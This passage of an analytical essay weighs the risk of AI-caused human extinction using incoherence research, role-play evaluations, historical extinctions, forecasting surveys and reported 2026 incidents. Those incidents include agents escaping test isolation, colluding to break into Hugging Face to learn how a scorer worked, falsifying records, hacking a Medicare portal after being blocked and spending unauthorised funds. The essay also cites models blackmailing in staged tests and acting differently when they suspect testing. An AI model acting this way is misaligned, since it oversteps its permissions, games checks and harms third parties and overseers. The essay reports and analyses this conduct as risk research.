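Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly, and its share of the error stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. A better model can therefore be more "incoherent". Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 15 and 20. The total error falls from 100 to 35, but variance's share rises from 40% to 57%.

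The researchers also built a toy version of a goal-seeking AI by training small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than a determined campaign. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. This matters for extinction because killing everyone on purpose takes many steps in the same direction. If a hundred copies of an AI each push one unit left or right at random, the net push is typically about ten units, compared with a hundred if they all push the same way.

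An AI could cause an accident without having a goal, but the damage from accidents is usually limited. An accident could kill every human only if the AI were already running something capable of that, such as an industry large enough to overheat the planet.

### Objections to the Hot Mess study

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the study's definition of incoherence. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the formula, nearly all of its error is incoherent, but it hardly ever makes an error. He sees no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue a goal against our interests. One of the study's researchers replied in the comments that we would still be in a much better position with such a model, because any unwanted goal would vary between copies and over time.

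That reply is reasonable for a single task, but a tiny consistent error can matter a great deal if it accumulates. Suppose each action pushes the world 0.01 units in a bad direction on average, with random variation of about one unit. The error-incoherence is 99.99%. After a million actions, the consistent pushes add up to 10,000 units, while the random ones mostly cancel out, typically leaving about 1,000. Real errors would accumulate like this only if they point the same way in different tasks, which the study didn't measure.

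RobertM also complains that the study assumes away deceptive schemers. The researcher answers that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true once the schemer acts on its plan, but until then a good one would give the right answers and show no error of either kind. The study also used tasks with well-defined correct answers, and it says that it can't confidently measure hidden goals. It also accepts that an AI could coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers had trained it to pursue.

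*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts at a question disagree more with one another. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two answers, while a long one can make several look plausible. If so, the increase in disagreement would come from how the question works, whichever model was answering, and the correlation, though real, would reveal little about AI.

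Several commenters thought the approach missed what companies are trying to build. Customers want agents that can work on difficult projects for days, which takes a lot of consistency. The models that now complete 32-step network attacks are much better at staying consistent than the ones in the study, which dated from the summer of 2025. One commenter also pointed out that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a weaker one if the gap were large enough.

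The researchers conceded part of this and revised their blog post. One of them wrote that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which is whether a model's errors agree across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The finding is still useful as a description of how one generation of models failed, and it gives a reason to doubt that greater size automatically makes an AI single-minded.

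### What a role-play can show

A role-play can prove that a model is capable of choosing something terrible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use, because researchers search for situations that bring out bad behaviour. The 96% blackmail rate, for example, was measured in a fictional scenario that made blackmail the easiest way out.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a variant of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be misleading, as may bad behaviour if the model thinks it is helping to write fiction.

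Passing every test also does not rule out rare failures. A model that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

The victims in these experiments were one executive, an enemy country or a fictional company. None of the experiments tested whether a model would work for a long period to kill every human, through the steps that RAND found necessary.

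A test for hostility would also fail to detect the danger MIRI describes, in which an AI kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else. The honeypots are more informative about that danger than the nuclear games, even though their stakes are much lower, because they test whether an agent with a harmless assignment will attack other people's systems to help complete it.

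## The record: past extinctions, human disasters and AI incidents

Tests can't reproduce the arrival of something more capable than everything around it. The nearest historical case is the spread of modern humans out of Africa, when many other species died out. People who expect AI to cause human extinction often cite this case as a precedent, because humans are the only generally capable species we know of.

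### What humans did to other species

About 50,000 years ago, the continents had some 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms. By 10,000 years ago, at least 97 of them were gone, according to Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (*Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, 2004). The losses differed greatly between regions.

| Region | Share of large mammal genera lost |
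|---|---|
| Australia | 88% |
| South America | 83% |
| North America | 72% |
| Eurasia | 36% |
| Africa | 18% |

Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to people, since the climate was changing too. The cause is clearer on islands. In New Zealand, a few thousand Polynesian settlers without metal tools wiped out all nine species of moa, a group of flightless birds, within about two centuries.

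Losses since 1500 look much smaller. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about 85 mammal species and 160 bird species as extinct, roughly 1.5% of each group. The true figure for all animals is probably higher, because researchers don't monitor most snails and insects. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) estimates that 7.5% to 13% of all known species may have gone extinct since 1500.

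Hardly any of these extinctions were intentional. Sailors and fur hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow for food within 27 years of its discovery, though they would presumably have preferred a lasting supply. Ships brought rats and cats to islands whose birds had no defence against them. An intergovernmental panel on biodiversity concluded in 2023 that invasive species had played a major part in 60% of recorded extinctions. One exception is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that the Tasmanian government paid people to kill. But humans have spent far more effort trying to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, and both remain abundant.

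This pattern supports MIRI's claim that a capable agent can wipe out others as a side effect, but it is much less helpful for estimating how likely that is. The precedent suggests a probability of 88% if humanity is like the large mammals of Australia, and about 1.5% if it is like the average mammal since 1500. We breed slowly, like most of the large mammals that went extinct, but we are also numerous, adaptable and spread over every continent, like rats. More extinctions may also follow, since about a quarter of surviving mammal species are now threatened.

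The Neanderthals may be a closer match, since they made tools, used fire and were probably not far behind us in intelligence. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Nobody knows whether competition, violence, disease or their small numbers mattered most. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

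The biggest problem with comparing AI to the humans who hunted mammoths is that people build AI. Developers choose what to train, test the result and discard versions that behave badly. In this respect, AI is more like a dog than an invading hunter, because people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that got on with people. But dogs never became cleverer than their breeders, and there is no precedent for a species selecting something more capable than itself. People also give AI systems computers, money and access to one another's networks, whereas early humans got no such help from mammoths.

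One common explanation for Africa's low losses is that its animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for so long that they adapted as hunting improved, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. If that is right, gradual exposure to weaker AI could help people too, and people can learn from an accident within weeks instead of waiting for evolution. Gradual exposure would help much less if a dangerous system appeared before people had learned the right lesson from weaker ones.

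### The worst disasters people have survived

Human history includes disasters large enough to have ended whole societies. The worst of them still left many survivors.

| Disaster | Population counted | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | Europe | 25–50% |
| Collapse of indigenous American populations, 1492–1600 | The Americas | About 90% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | World | About 1–5% |
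| Second World War | World | About 3% |

The Black Death killed between 20 and 40 million people in Europe, assuming the continent had 80 million people beforehand. That was 5% to 9% of a world population of about 440 million. The plague also killed people in Asia and North Africa, but the death tolls there are much less certain.

The population collapse in the Americas was worse. *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas After 1492* (Alexander Koch and colleagues, 2019) estimated that about 60 million people lived there before Europeans arrived and that the population fell by 90% over the following century, to around six million. The loss amounted to about a tenth of humanity. Diseases from Europe and Africa caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger made the diseases deadlier.

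Reducing today's 8 billion people to a single survivor would take about ten successive losses of 90%. The worst demographic collapse in recorded history amounted to one such loss, and it was confined to two continents. But the ten losses needn't be equally difficult to cause. Something that reached everyone could cause all ten at once, and a population of a few hundred might die out without any further disaster.

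Some small peoples did disappear, including the Beothuk of Newfoundland, who probably never numbered more than a couple of thousand. European settlers cut them off from the coast where they fished, and disease and violence killed many of them. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the settlers, died in 1829. The fate of the Beothuk is closer to the outcome MIRI fears than the Black Death was, because a stronger group moved in permanently and took what the Beothuk needed to live.

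### Why the record contains no human extinction

A list of past human disasters can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The absence of an extinction from the list is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose 1,000 planets each have one intelligent species, and each species has a 50% chance of dying out in its first 200,000 years. About 500 species survive, and the historians of each one find that their species has never gone extinct. If the chance were 1%, historians on about 990 planets would find the same.

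Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called a related effect the *anthropic shadow*. If a type of disaster often kills everyone, survivors tend to find few examples of it in their recent past and so underestimate how often it happens.

The effect is strong only for disasters that leave nobody, or almost nobody, to look back. A war that killed 90% of people would leave 10% alive to record it. The absence of such a war is therefore ordinary evidence that one is unlikely, though the evidence is limited because nuclear weapons have existed for only two or three generations. We can thus learn more from history about global catastrophes than about extinction.

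One way round the problem is to ask how long humanity has lasted. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, started from the fact that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly probability of extinction is *p*, the chance of lasting that long is:

P(survival) = (1 − *p*)^200,000

If *p* is one in 14,000, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so a natural risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our existence. If *p* is one in 87,000, the chance is about 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the selection effect could undermine these limits and thought it unlikely, partly because the limits fit the lifespans of other mammal species, whose extinction would still leave humans to observe it. But they restricted the result to natural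 risks, and surviving 200,000 years without AI can't show that AI is safe.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Harford's suggestion that smaller losses might teach us about larger ones can be put into numbers. The sizes of wars and epidemics often follow something close to a power law, in which disasters become rarer by a constant factor each time their size is multiplied by ten. For an event that kills at least a million people, the law is:

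P(at least *x* deaths) = (*x* ÷ 1,000,000)^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as their death tolls rise. Eight billion is 8,000 times a million, so the probability that an event that kills at least a million people kills everyone is 8,000^(−*a*).

| Exponent | At least 80 million die | At least 800 million die | 8 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 11% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
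| *a* = 1 | 1.25% | 0.125% | 0.0125% |

The lower exponent is realistic for wars. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, analysed battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found an exponent of about 0.53. But historical death tolls are too uncertain to determine *a* precisely, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the estimated probability of extinction almost ninetyfold. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data, since the largest of Clauset's wars killed about 17 million people in battle and extinction would mean 8 billion deaths, nearly 500 times as many.

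A more basic reason to distrust the last column is that a power law doesn't cap deaths at the number of people alive. With *a* = 0.5, it gives a 0.8% chance that the event kills 16 billion. It also gives a disaster that had already killed half of humanity a 71% chance of killing the other half, which ignores that the last survivors would be harder to reach than the first victims. If twenty events a century killed at least a million people each, the same law would put the risk of extinction at about 20% per century. That is hard to believe, but because of the selection effect, we can't refute it from our survival alone.

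In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb adjusted the law so that a war can't kill more people than there are. With their formula and *a* = 0.5, the chance that an event killing at least a million people kills all but one person is about 0.2%, a fifth of the unadjusted figure. The formula makes the probability of killing everyone exactly zero, but this isn't reassuring, because it follows from the shape of the curve Cirillo and Taleb chose and not from anything they learned about wars.

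The law could also make extinction look too unlikely. It describes wars and diseases that subsided, and no disease can deliberately seek out survivors. If an AI could, its death toll wouldn't come from the same distribution, and the historical exponent would be of little use in predicting it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AI's record is short, and the cases companies have disclosed all involved local harm. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the July intrusion into Hugging Face the most severe misaligned activity it has found from its models. "Misaligned" here means the models did things their developers had neither authorised nor wanted.

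OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

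The damage was serious for the companies but small compared with the disasters above. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

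The agents were trying to pass a test that included some impossible problems. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. The agents had found a way to get the required answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they got their answers.

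Neither account describes any wish to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who works there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The intrusion could still have been dangerous, just as hunters drove the sea cow to extinction without trying to.

It is more troubling that over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI adds that some stopped thinking about their own problems and began gaining access and collecting credentials that might be useful later. This is probably the clearest case so far of instrumental convergence outside a staged test. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop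 the transfer of private data.

### Anthropic's three cases and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the worst of these cases, Claude stole credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude published harmful software, which ran on 15 real computers before the hosting site removed it.

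All six runs were hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests. The models mostly assumed that the real targets were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but then reasoned that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

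In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Officials had rated it "low", according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for its handling of the response.

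This small case may be better evidence about disposition than Anthropic's, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It got past an obstacle while pursuing an ordinary goal. Similarly, another OpenAI model paid for part of a task from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. It had considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the money was effectively abandoned. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October.

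The list is certainly incomplete. A security company quoted in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* had collected 59 publicly reported cases from several developers, with a median delay of 70 days between incident and disclosure. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it. The record of AI incidents may be missing the best-concealed ones, and the record of extinctions has a similar gap because historians can't observe the worst cases.

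### Whether the incidents point towards extinction

An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. On this reading, agents in 2026 showed early versions of what a takeover would need. They escaped confinement, divided up work, gathered access they hadn't been given and worked on concealment. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries, though only in small tests meant to fool the scorer. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell says such events are already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. He describes the agents as having taken over a large part of OpenAI, while OpenAI's own account describes one research cluster.

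The opposite reading is that these were security failures caused by AI agents instead of people. Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, blames an error in setting up the tests. He told Bloomberg that he considers the risk of extinction this decade "very close to zero" (*Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*). He has an obvious interest in blaming a setup error. That explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, but it doesn't cover the agents at OpenAI, which broke out through previously unknown flaws. A better argument for this reading is that the behaviour depended on the conditions. In later tests, OpenAI found that the setup and instructions it uses for the public ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

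None of these disclosures reports a death, so we can't extrapolate a power law in deaths from them. The harms they do report, such as stolen passwords, wouldn't amount to extinction even on a much larger scale. The cases should raise our estimate of the chance that AI systems might escape control, because agents kept going when they knew they were out of bounds. But they provide almost no information about whether a system that had gained control would let people live. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the question closest to this one, which is whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

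In the July incident, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after an alarm about its own systems. The agents were still running on computers that people owned and could switch off. Agents that kept running after their operators tried to stop them would be a much larger step towards losing control, even if they did less damage.

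## Surveys and forecasts: extinction and lesser catastrophes compared

A forecast of extinction is easier to interpret if the same person has also forecast a lesser catastrophe. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, forecast both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people who had predicted near-term events unusually well. The Institute published the results in 2023.

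The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe ÷ extinction | 5.6 | 4 |

The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' medians imply 25%. These shares are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

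The experts thought extinction from AI was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, which the experts thought was 5.6 times as likely. The experts thought it only 1.4 times as likely that a catastrophe, if it happened, would lead to extinction.

Both shares may be too high. Clauset's power law for wars would give about a 30% chance that an event killing a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. That is probably an overestimate, and both shares are not far below it. The threshold of 5,000 also counts some outcomes as extinction that people might recover from, if Vermeer is right that a few thousand survivors could rebuild the population. A forecaster could still defend 25% by arguing that an AI able to kill 800 million people would probably be able to kill everyone else.

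Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were mostly settled within a year or two, and they did badly on AI. In the tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to think the superforecasters underestimated how soon AI would become capable, and perhaps how soon it could cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about what share of such catastrophes would leave nobody alive.

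*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but that neither side changed the other's views much.

### Same capability, different forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with two groups of 11 people that disagreed strongly with each other about AI. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, according to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial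 collaboration on AI risk*.

By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so a takeover that left many people alive in a booming economy would not count.

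The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed sharply about extinction, but almost agreed about how likely AI was to become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed over how soon AI would go far beyond human ability in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

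As a check, the researchers also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. If AI accounts for nearly all of this risk, the concerned group thought around 60% of such disasters would amount to an existential catastrophe, while the sceptics thought about 12% would. Unlike those in the tournament, these participants seem to have disagreed about how often such a disaster would be existential, as well as how likely one is. But each group had only 11 hand-picked people, so a couple of unusual answers could change the medians considerably.

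The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. The sceptics mostly expected any bad outcomes to come later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

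This convergence is striking, but the second question both covered a longer period and included outcomes that people survive. We can't tell from those medians how much each change contributed. A sceptic can think AI might make life miserable in the year 2700 without thinking it will probably kill everyone.

More evidence might not bring the groups closer to agreement soon. The researchers looked for questions that events would settle by 2030. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said demonstrations of such abilities would persuade them more than theory would. They gave their forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

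### One question for two outcomes

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered in autumn 2023. Each participant saw at most one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

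| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three questions combine extinction and disempowerment, so an answer of 5% could mean a 4.9% chance of disempowerment and a 0.1% chance of extinction, or the reverse. The gap between the two probabilities can be large in actual forecasts too, since Christiano expected most people to die in only about half of AI takeovers.

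Nobody's probability of extinction should be higher than their probability of extinction or disempowerment, so the merged question in the first row still implies a median of 5% or less for extinction, though it doesn't set a minimum.

The median probability in the second row is twice that in the first, though it should be lower. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, since people could also destroy themselves with AI that obeys them. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

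Another question in the survey comes closer to testing the inference from capability to extinction. It asked participants to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Just over two-thirds of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The typical AI researcher surveyed therefore did not think extinction likely even assuming very general capability, though 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

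The 9% is also lower than the means in the table, even though this question assumes the AI arrives and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction or disempowerment. People may have given lower answers because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

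Participants were less convinced about what AI systems would tend to do than about what they would be able to do. The survey listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median estimated probability was below 50%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and criticised those that told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans would exist. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey considered an outcome like extinction in two questions, and that all four versions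 of these questions produced medians of 5% or 10%.

This is a good reply to the worry that one badly worded question produced the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions mention extinction and come from the same survey. If people who dislike the survey's perspective tend to decline, as he did, their opinions will be missing however the questions are worded. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, which is normal for a large expert survey but low enough that this effect could be large.

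AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the 1,489 answers on the probability of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted responded.

The median can double without a large change of opinion, because people like round numbers and many answer exactly 5% or 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents already gave at least 10%, depending on the question. A move from 5% to 10% by fewer than one respondent in ten could therefore be enough to double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. These answers predate the AI intrusions of 2026, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

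Survey results can depend more on who answers than on when they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the merged question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, presumably because people who are already worried are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the question to 241 AI models. The result agrees with the fourth survey's median, but this agreement is worth very little as evidence, since the models learned from text in which people discuss these same numbers.

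### A million deaths and eight billion

In MIT FutureTech's 2026 survey, experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The survey was a Delphi study, so the experts answered over several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 272 eligible experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Most of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

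These experts were forecasting catastrophe rather than extinction. An event counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,300 of those now alive. An event could meet the financial threshold without any deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005.

Under the power laws from the previous section, a 10% chance of a million deaths would correspond to a chance of extinction between one in 80,000 and one in 900. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but they show how little we can infer about extinction from the 10% alone.

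News reports can make forecasts of extinction and lesser catastrophes hard to tell apart. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. It then says that not all estimates are so alarming, citing the Delphi study's 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. NDTV states the study's threshold, but a reader who remembers only the percentages would think that Hinton and the experts agreed.

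*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, conducted in May and June 2026, that used two very different thresholds. One was an event caused by AI with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

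For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, the experts' median depended on how fast AI improved by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is close to the premise of the inference. The experts' median forecasts make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely with greater capability. Even so, they think it 90% likely that a world with such AI gets through the century without AI killing a tenth of humanity. The post reports no forecast for extinction. If a quarter of catastrophes ended in extinction, the share implied by the tournament experts' forecasts, the chance of extinction would be 2.5%. This is only an illustration, because the tournament surveyed different people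 four years earlier, but it would take a very different view of the last step to make extinction the expected result.

Forecasters in the survey disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prevent larger ones. Some expected a warning event to lead to protective laws before any AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Ten per cent of what, and by when

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted a series of personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed Coxon and gave an estimate of his own. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these and specifies the conditions attached to each. SMARTmania adds one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* includes an older one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

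| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
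| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |

Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are the easiest to compare, because they are for the same outcome and roughly the same period. Irving's could be consistent with both, since someone might put extinction at 10% within a decade and 50% eventually. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so his overall estimate could be much lower. Amodei's figure could cover almost any terrible outcome.

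Small changes in wording can alter a forecast's period or outcome. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, which runs to 2036. A summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says instead that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", although the article below it gives the right period. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Coxon did mention the end of the decade, but gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, has extinction in the headline but quotes Christiano on an irreversible loss of control, which is not the same outcome.

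Some speakers say explicitly that they mean extinction. Nate Soares told Scripps News that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and that he thought this was the most likely outcome. His forecast most needs evidence about the final step, from catastrophe to extinction, because it would be wrong if anyone survived.

Six estimates also can't substitute for a survey. Irving's and Nanda's come from interviews that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are overrepresented, and that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews. People who think extinction is likely have more reason to join a safety team and to agree to such an interview. They have also read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than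 if they had reached it independently. Nanda called his figure absurdly high, meaning that nobody should accept such a risk.

### Can anyone know these numbers?

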